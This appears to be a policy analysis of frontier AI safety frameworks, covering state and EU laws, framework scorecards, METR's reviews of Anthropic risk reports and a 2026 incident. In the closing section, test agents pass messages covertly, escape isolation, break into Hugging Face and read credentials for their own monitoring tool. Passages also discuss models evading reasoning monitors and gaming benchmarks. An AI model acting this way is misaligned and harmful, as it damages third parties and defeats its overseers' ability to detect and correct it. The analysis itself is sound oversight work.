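The California, Illinois and New York laws share a core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary. The California Legislature listed ten topics that a large developer's framework must cover: outside standards, capability thresholds, safeguards, pre-deployment reviews, third-party assessment, updates, protection of model weights, safety incidents, internal governance, and the company's own use of its models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*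 has almost exactly the same list. An earlier text from the New York State Senate required a "written safety and security protocol" before release, but legislators later amended the act to follow California's more closely.

| Legal text | Critical assumptions | Detection of violations | Corrective action |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter | The foreseeable conditions under which the company's reasons for accepting a model's risk would no longer hold | Measurable risk tiers, planned points for testing, and monitoring after release | Safeguards for each tier, and steps such as restricting or withdrawing a model whose risk is unacceptable |
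| California SB 53 | Not required | How the company sets and assesses capability thresholds and identifies incidents | How it applies safeguards and responds to incidents |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Not required | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Not required | As in California, plus a yearly outside audit of compliance | As in California |

Assumptions are the component most often missing. The state laws also require little about the other two, detection and corrective action, because a company only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic. A framework might cover two of the ten topics by stating that experts set the thresholds and that safeguards are proportionate to the risk, but nobody could name an observation that would show such a framework was failing.

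The European requirement is much closer to a list of critical assumptions. Suppose a company accepts the risk from a model because its filter blocks nearly all requests for help with biological weapons. The company would have to record that a reliable way around the filter would undermine this reasoning, and update its report on the model if someone found one. But the company decides how to watch for such a bypass, and without an indicator, it may go unnoticed for months. The full report goes to the EU's AI Office, while the public may see only a summary, so the Code makes plans easier for a regulator to assess than for anyone else.

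### Dates, penalties and incentives

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, three months after the governor signed it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The governor of Illinois signed that state's act on 7 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Latham & Watkins (2026), another law firm, says California and New York have no equivalent to the Illinois audit.

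| Legal text | In force | Maximum penalty | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, which the Code helps companies meet | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
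| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion in Europe and $1 million per violation in California. The company would need to commit 1,500 violations in California to face an equally large fine. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million. They had also removed the requirement to publish assessments of models in internal use, so the state would receive confidential summaries instead.

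A large developer in California can be fined for breaking its own framework, which makes published promises enforceable but also gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose a company promises to test each of ten models every month and misses 12 of the 120 tests in a year. If every missed test were a violation, it could face fines of up to $12 million. A rival that promised only to test "regularly" could run half as many tests and probably face no fines. The actual fines are hard to predict because it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

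The law discourages vagueness in only a few places. A large developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about how it follows its framework, although statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. If it changes the framework materially, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This makes it unlawful to keep a material change secret, but a company can still weaken a threshold and wait up to 30 days to explain why.

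None of the reporting deadlines limits how long a company takes to detect an incident, because they all run from when the company learns of it. A developer could overlook a serious incident for half a year, report it to California two weeks after finding it, and still meet the deadline. California and Illinois also define incidents narrowly. Their definition covers deaths, injuries and other harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company that found its monitoring missed half of all staged attacks would not have to report this as an incident, even though it had found a failed assumption.

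A regulator could fill some of these gaps by specifying what a framework must contain. A federal bill, summarised in July by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), would give a new Commerce Department official 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. If those requirements merely repeated the ten topics, a vague framework could still pass. They would add what the state laws lack if they required a framework to state, for each safety claim, an observation that would refute it.

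### Frameworks written for compliance

Some companies now have two frameworks, one for the law and one for their own policy. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. It is the company's official framework in California and a public summary of the longer document that the European Code requires.

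OpenAI commits to documenting why a model's risk is acceptable, "including reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". This is almost the wording of the European Code. OpenAI's framework does not list these conditions because they will differ between models, so readers have to look elsewhere to learn what its safety claims depend on.

For detection, OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into three tiers. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches the third tier if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Before deployment, the company tests the model against scores, set in advance, that suggest it may have reached a new tier. The tier descriptions do not include those scores, and the final decision is a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. An outsider could therefore tell which kinds of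 ability concern OpenAI, but not which test result would make it act.

Another difficulty with the loss-of-control tiers is that a model at the second tier might pass the tests meant to identify it. The criteria for that tier include being able to reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, including monitoring of the model's written reasoning. OpenAI takes two sensible precautions that partly address this. It has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold because it could not rule this out, and it treats a single attempt to elicit a model's abilities as showing the least the model can do. To rely on these precautions here, OpenAI would have to say what evidence could show that a model is not good at hiding its abilities, and it describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

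For corrective action, as in its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" an excessive risk before it deploys a model, but gives no number for the acceptable level. It lists several ways it might learn of an incident, including automated monitoring, staff reports, user complaints and calls from the press. Response teams investigate and contain the incident under a separate response plan. The framework sets no time limit for containment and includes only a promise to meet legal reporting deadlines.

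Having two documents also affects what California can enforce. OpenAI has named the *Frontier Governance Framework* as the document California's law covers, and says its older Preparedness Framework describes practices that sometimes go beyond legal requirements. California would probably find it harder to fine the company for breaking a stricter promise that appeared only in the older document, though it could still act against a misleading statement about risk. A reader who finds a strong commitment should therefore check which document contains it.

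### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

A plan can meet the legal minimum and still be poor. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the risk management organisation SaferAI compared twelve company frameworks with a much more demanding standard. The standard comes from a method by Campos and colleagues, which pairs indicators of risk with indicators of how well the safeguards work.

They scored each framework on 65 criteria, giving 780 scores in all. A topic the company did not mention received 0%, partial treatment 25%, and the highest possible standard 100%. The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them and setting thresholds, treating them, and governance. Each group counts for a quarter of the total, and within each group the scorers gave more weight to the criteria they thought more important.

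| Company | Identifying risks | Analysis and thresholds | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Cohere (lowest of the twelve) | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
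| Best score on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

Several criteria test whether a company has justified an assumption, such as that its list of dangers leaves out nothing important. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, scored above 10% for explaining why they excluded certain dangers. OpenAI includes a danger only if it meets certain conditions, such as being plausible, measurable and severe, but does not explain which condition the excluded dangers fail.

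The plan from Cohere, a Canadian developer, leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons and models that act or copy themselves autonomously, because the company considers studies of these dangers methodologically immature. That is a poor reason to assume that the dangers are small, since immature research leaves their size unknown. But Cohere has at least written down its assumption, so readers can challenge it, while other companies leave their readers to guess.

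Meta scored highest for risk modelling, at 41%, because it publishes scenarios that lead from a model's abilities to a catastrophe. In one of them, a model breaks into a well-defended corporate network without human help. A critic can examine each step and ask whether Meta tests for it. But no company published the probability or severity of its scenarios, and none scored above 10% for having a process to discover new kinds of danger. A company without such a process is unlikely to learn that its list of dangers is incomplete.

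The results for detection and corrective action were also poor. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its plan used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Most wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell who would make the final decision or who could veto it. At least half of the companies scored zero for having an executive responsible for risk. Anthropic scored 75% on that criterion, which shows that a company can create and describe such a post.

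The last row of the table gives the score of a hypothetical framework that matches the best company on each criterion. It would reach 54%, three times the median, so companies could improve greatly by copying one another. This figure may be somewhat too high, because taking the best of twelve scores favors any that were too generous. Even so, it weakens the argument that companies need better science before they can write better frameworks, particularly in governance, where the best available practices would score 75%.

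The order of the companies is less certain than the general finding. Anthropic finished one point ahead of OpenAI, entirely because of governance. If the governance criteria made up less than about 19% of the total instead of 25%, and the other three groups shared the rest equally, OpenAI would lead. A few close scoring decisions could have the same effect. Raising a company's score on one criterion of average weight from 25% to 50% adds about 0.4 points to its overall score, so three such changes would close the gap.

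Two of the scorers, Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos, helped to develop the method behind the criteria, so a company with a sound but different method might lose marks. SaferAI had also contributed to G42's framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their quotations and reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they favoured G42. They describe the standard as aspirational, and a score of 34% does not mean that a company is 34% safe.

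### Grades for existential safety

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader, covering a company's conduct and research as well as its published plans. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI. For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The panel included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI; David Krueger of the University of Montreal; and Yi Zeng of Renmin University of China.

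Existential safety was the weakest area, and it is the closest to the subject of a safety plan because it concerns whether a company is prepared to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
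| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Earlier assessments were similar. In the July 2025 edition, one reviewer wrote that none of the companies had "anything like a coherent, actionable plan" for keeping human-level AI safe and controllable. Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group’s latest report card* (2025) reported that the institute also found in December that no company had a plan for safe superintelligence. No company received higher than a D for existential safety that month, and five of the eight received an F, according to The Independent.

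The best grade has therefore risen from D to D+, or from 1.0 to 1.3 points on the institute's scale, which is too small a change to count as progress. If just one of the seven reviewers gave a C instead of an F, the average would rise by almost as much.

The panel's advice is more useful than the grades because much of it concerns specific parts of a plan. The panel recommends that Anthropic replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones and restore its commitment to pause, and that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule its safety advisers. The reviewers could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the agreement of senior executives. At xAI, they found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a deployment decision, so the company could detect a violation and have no planned response.

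Some reviewers also objected to how much companies rely on interpretability and on reading a model's reasoning, because "detection is not prevention". The objection is fair if a company has no plan for responding to a warning, but weaker if the warning comes early enough for someone to act.

Companies can answer the institute's questions before the panel grades them. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies took part in the survey for the first time in December 2025. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that five of the nine companies also replied in 2026, while Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Google DeepMind had objected that the July 2025 grades did not reflect all of its safety work. Any assessment that relies mainly on public documents is open to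 that objection, and a company can answer that objection by publishing more or by giving evidence to someone who can check it.

### Agreement between scorers

Readers can trust a score more if people working separately would have reached the same one. Neither assessment provides good evidence of this. At SaferAI, one researcher first scored three of the groups and another scored governance. Two more reviewed the scores, and the team revised them until little disagreement remained. This probably removed mistakes, but it cannot show how closely the four would have agreed if they had scored separately.

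The Future of Life Institute averages its reviewers' grades and keeps the individual grades confidential. A D+ could mean that all seven reviewers gave a D+ and agree that the company is badly prepared. It could also mean that they disagree widely, because three B-'s, one D and three F's also average to a D+ (1.3 points). The institute could publish the spread of the grades without naming who gave which.

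The reviewers also choose their own weights, which may explain some inconsistent grades. Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and DeepSeek have not published safety frameworks, and the institute attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation. Yet Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai received a D- for safety frameworks, while DeepSeek received an F.

Five companies appear in both assessments, which allows a rough check of one against the other. SaferAI ranked their frameworks in the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI. The institute's grades for frameworks give the same order, except that Google DeepMind is ahead of Meta. Only five of the 120 possible rankings would match SaferAI's at least this closely, so the agreement is unlikely to be chance. Both scorers may still overlook the same problems, and they looked at different versions of some documents. SaferAI assessed Anthropic's policy of May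 2025, before the company dropped its pledge to pause.

Scorers agree less when they look beyond the frameworks. AI Lab Watch, another project that rates developers, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI scored them within a point of each other. Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored only written commitments, while other assessments also count research and reports on individual models. Scores based only on commitments are more useful for learning what Meta has promised, and the broader ones for learning how much safety work it does.

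### Wording and conduct

SaferAI deliberately scores "we may consider" lower than "we will". This is reasonable, because nobody can predict from the first phrase what the company will do. Google DeepMind lost marks for passages such as one saying that a measure "may be updated if deemed necessary". But a company could also gain marks by changing only its verbs.

The scores measure whether a company has made a commitment, not how good it is. A company could set its biological threshold at the point where a model can design and produce a new pathogen with no human help. This threshold is clear, so it could score well, even though a model would be dangerous long before reaching it. A company can also earn marks for promising an outside audit and then choose an auditor who lacks the expertise to find problems. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that judging quality would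 require internal documents and data on whether the safeguards work.

A score also cannot show whether a company follows its plan. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the institute's grades do not certify how safely any model performs in use. The panel, which considered evidence up to 3 June 2026, ranked OpenAI first for assessing risk, largely because it ran a broad range of tests and worked with outside testers. In July, agents taking part in one of OpenAI's tests broke into Hugging Face. The ranking may still have been right, because it compared OpenAI with other companies and not with what safety required, but a customer would have been wrong to infer from it that OpenAI had its tests under control.

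xAI shows how much a reader can miss by scoring a single document. The company had committed to sharing evaluation results, but Stelling and colleagues report that it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the usual report on the model. A draft of its framework had contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded them. The final framework, published that August, no longer included those thresholds. Someone who scored only the final text would mark xAI down for the missing thresholds, without learning that one of its models had already passed them.

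## What outside reviewers found when given company evidence

A reviewer with access to a company's evidence can sometimes tell whether the company has understated its own findings, which someone who reads only published documents cannot do. In 2026 METR reviewed parts of two Anthropic risk reports and separately measured how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed one of its own thresholds, though Anthropic had told the public it had not.

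### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's second risk report, published on 14 August, is 186 pages long and covers February to July 2026. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, and its new models were getting nearly full marks on its best task-based tests, so those tests no longer showed how much better one model was than the last.

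Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that guard against misuse. The discovery made its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons look too favourable. An assumption about its safeguards had apparently been false for months before anyone who could act on it found out.

Anthropic also disclosed lapses in its own conduct. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, discusses a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, and training that exposed models' written reasoning to grading pressure. Such pressure can make the reasoning less reliable for monitoring. Scoring Anthropic's published framework could not have revealed these lapses, and outsiders know about them only because the company reported them.

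### The review of the February report

METR (2026) had already reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. In May, METR agreed with this conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it.

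Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was of little use for judging the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also mistakenly counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's broadest objection was that the argument left out a stage before full automation, in which AI greatly speeds up research while people still take part.

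METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. It was persuaded by evidence that arrived after Opus 4.6 was released, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. This evidence is reassuring about Opus 4.6 but not about the method of assessment, because a company deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet have post-release evidence.

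The review did have an effect. METR wrote a second version of it to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. METR also recommended larger surveys with finer answer options, and indicators that would give earlier notice of AI progress.

### The misalignment review of 20 October

The review of the misalignment section was more limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after hearing from the company but did not change its conclusions.

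Reviewers who work only from a company's own account can find weak inferences and contradictions in it, but not incidents that the company omitted or missed. A reviewer who read only the Nimrod's safety case, for example, would not have learned how common fuel leaks were.

The veto also matters even though Anthropic did not use it, because if a company can block a review, the published reviews may be disproportionately favourable. METR reduced this problem by disclosing the veto, but readers still cannot tell how many reviews were never published.

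### A threshold with two readings

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains an early warning threshold for automated research, named "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its investigation of Anthropic, summarises the July 2026 version of the threshold as two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Anthropic must observe or expect capability progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. This acceleration must also be plausibly due to the automation of research rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

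Anthropic acknowledged in the public August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

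METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) concludes that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but that the company had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then.

Anthropic and METR could disagree partly because there are two ways to measure a doubling. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Cotra's summary instead compares current progress with an earlier period. The same evidence can give different answers. METR later estimated that by October benchmark scores were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase in the pace of progress. If the causes simply add up, AI contributed 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and the rate without AI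 would have been 1.18:

compared with the earlier rate: 1.9 / 1 = 1.9

compared with the rate without AI: 1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6

If the comparison is with a world without AI and the share is still 80%, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the earlier rate before Anthropic crossed the threshold.

The wording also does not specify how sure Anthropic must be that the threshold has been crossed. If its best estimate must reach two, an estimate just below two does not count as crossing, even though there is a substantial chance that the true figure is two or higher. METR's reading suits an early warning better, because a warning issued only when a doubling is more likely than not will often come late. Anthropic could reply that a threshold based on mere plausibility would produce too many false alarms.

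The policy could settle both points by, for example, counting the threshold as crossed once Anthropic or an outside evaluator sees at least a 25% chance that capabilities are advancing at twice their average rate for 2024 and 2025. People could still disagree about the evidence, but they would all be estimating the same thing.

METR could think that Anthropic had crossed the threshold and still call the risk low because the threshold is an early warning, which should come before the danger. AI was mostly helping people do research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR's low rating applies to the July models, not the stronger ones that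 followed.

The disagreement made little practical difference in August, because passing the threshold obliges Anthropic to show an outside reviewer a nearly complete version of any heavily redacted report, and it had already given METR a private version. In early November, Anthropic stated in the filing for its planned share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met it.

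### How much Anthropic's progress has sped up

METR based the November review on a larger investigation, which it published on the same day as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, records of computing use, staff surveys and counts of code changes. METR also conducted about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

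The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. The table shows how much the answer depends on the method.

| Measure | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | METR's main analysis, which counts only the uncertainty in each model's score |
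| Growth in AECI scores under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fit about equally well |
| Overall progress on well-specified tasks | About twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR | The judgement of most of the METR team, using all the evidence |
| Productivity of staff with the best internal model | About 12 times | Informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence |

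The benchmark scores alone could fit anything from almost no acceleration to nearly threefold, so METR's belief that the true figure is probably about twofold depends heavily on evidence that outsiders cannot see. The result also applies only to tasks that someone can specify clearly and grade, so it may overstate how much faster Anthropic is getting at open-ended research.

Access to unreleased models still improved the estimate. thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could explain the data as a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived. The newer internal models make that explanation much harder to defend, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He also notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so they are less likely to have found a doubling because they were looking for one.

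The cause of the increase is less certain than its speed. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest of these. The estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff had reached no consensus.

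A twelvefold gain for individual researchers might seem to conflict with a twofold gain for the company. Cotra explains how they could fit together. A company's capabilities grow through more training compute and better algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress, and she uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour, L, and computing power for experiments, C. If these matter equally, then:

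rate of finding better algorithms ∝ L^0.5 × C^0.5

If C stays the same, doubling this rate takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten because researchers use up the easiest ideas first.

This is close to the 12 that staff reported, but the match is weak evidence because the exponent is an assumption. Tripling the rate would take about five times as much labour if the exponent for labour were 0.7, and about 39 times as much if it were 0.3.

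METR also saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress within 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and it warned that it might have missed some. This is a reason for caution about any review with less access, including METR's own review of the misalignment section, because data the reviewers did not see might have changed their conclusions.

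### What Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a full assessment of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks and much of METR's case that AI caused the acceleration. METR could disclose that a redaction existed and whether a finding depended on it, but not what it covered. METR said the public had to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal.

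Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research, though it was "hard to say exactly how much". He said the details were redacted because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing them might show other developers how to go faster, which would add to the risk that METR was worried about.

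The risk of giving competitors a roadmap is a good reason to hide techniques they could copy, but a weaker reason to hide results that reveal only how fast Anthropic is moving. An outsider cannot tell how much of the redacted material is of each kind. Redacting commercially sensitive material protects the company rather than the public, so Anthropic would help readers by stating whether it made each redaction for that reason or to avoid providing a roadmap.

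Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outsiders cannot yet audit AI safety in the usual sense, because companies do not make standard claims that someone could cleanly verify or refute. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and a model may score well on alignment benchmarks only because training taught it to game them. Publishing verdicts without the evidence also prevents other researchers from working out better methods or learning where the reviewers went wrong.

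More people could check the evidence without it being published. A second group of evaluators could read the full assessment and write down its own estimate before seeing METR's. If it also arrived at about two, the public would have much more reason to believe the figure. thezvi wants Congress to obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary. Anthropic could also promise to publish each redacted passage after a fixed period, once competitors had little to gain from it.

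McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish an analysis within weeks, including where the company stood relative to its policy. To settle the dispute about the threshold, that analysis would need to state which rates it compares, how likely a doubling is and how much of it is due to AI. It would also need to explain why the public August report omitted the doubt expressed in the private version.

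### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team now has access similar to an employee's. The team has six people, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR agreed to the October review before this arrangement, and McCandlish describes the investigation of research speed as also separate from the arrangement.

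| | Misalignment review | Investigation of research speed | Embedded team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The internal risk report only | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Tools and systems broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors |
| What Anthropic can block | The whole review or any part of it | Any non-public information | Only narrowly defined passages |
| METR's protection | It disclosed the veto and the absence of redactions | It could disclose redactions and whether findings depended on them | It can publicly question redactions |

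The embedded team still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* adds that METR needs no prior approval to publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices. Other evaluators start with fewer permissions. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August report, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

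Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and he expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

To illustrate his concern, suppose a company makes 1,000 safety decisions in a year, and three contain a serious error. Reviewers who checked 50 decisions at random would have about a 14% chance of finding at least one of the three. Good reviewers do not choose at random, and employee-level access helps them find the decisions that matter. But a report that they found nothing would mean little unless they also said how much they had checked.

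METR's independence is also open to question. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for risk assessments, but it accepts access and free model use from AI companies, both for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. METR needs access to do its main work, so it has a reason to avoid losing it. METR did contradict Anthropic about the threshold, which is some evidence against undue influence, but a single case cannot show what it would do if a harsher finding put the relationship at risk.

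NDTV reports a wider concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. It also reports that both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more open as talks went on. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. These terms would make it harder to hide a finding, but a company could still pick a lenient evaluator. A regulator could prevent this by assigning evaluators or requiring a company to keep the same one for several years.

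METR also has no announced power to delay a model. The terms that Anthropic announced cover what METR may see and publish, so it can warn the public. Its warning about the threshold came 113 days after 15 July, the date of the models it had assessed. If progress was twice as fast as before, that equals more than seven months of progress at the earlier rate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October. An embedded team could give such warnings sooner, because it can start work before Anthropic finishes a risk report.

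## How detection and correction performed in the incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents that companies were testing or training repeatedly broke into other organisations' systems. These incidents tested safety plans under real conditions. For several of the incidents, the companies have published enough dates to show how long detection and response took.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It relied instead on isolating the agents in closed environments without direct internet access, so the critical assumption was that this isolation would hold.

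OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes a failure in which agents left each other messages through a shared internal service, reached the internet, and searched Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, for answers to their tasks. On 11 July they entered its production systems, where they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

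Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first. It cut off the agents on 13 July, according to Dubach, who summarises the company's timeline of 17,613 recorded actions. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and had told law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

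On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity inside its network. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July and linked the agents to the attack, and OpenAI announced its involvement a day later. OpenAI took nine days to learn that agents it was running had attacked anyone, while Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack in about two days without being able to identify the attacker.

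### Warnings before the breach

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before 11 July.

| Date | What staff learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not grasp that agents were communicating |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents that were using the message board and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
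| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the shared service | They took it offline, closed the known routes and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert reported unusual activity by accounts linked to the shared service | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach and reached people who could have stopped the test. Detection had worked, at least in part, but the decision that followed was wrong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI as admitting that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". If a written rule had required stopping the test whenever agents left their assigned environment, the on-call staff would not have had to judge how serious the activity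 was.

The repair of early July failed in a different way. Agents regained internet access at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, within about a day of the restart. Responders had closed the routes they knew about, so a check of those routes would have passed. It would have been better to resume only after a strong model had been instructed to look for any other way out and had failed to find one.

The delay on 19 July also allowed agents to read 956 stored secrets two hours and forty minutes after the alert, while the tests were still running. These included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, so the agents had begun to threaten OpenAI's means of detection as well as its containment.

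### What the investigations covered

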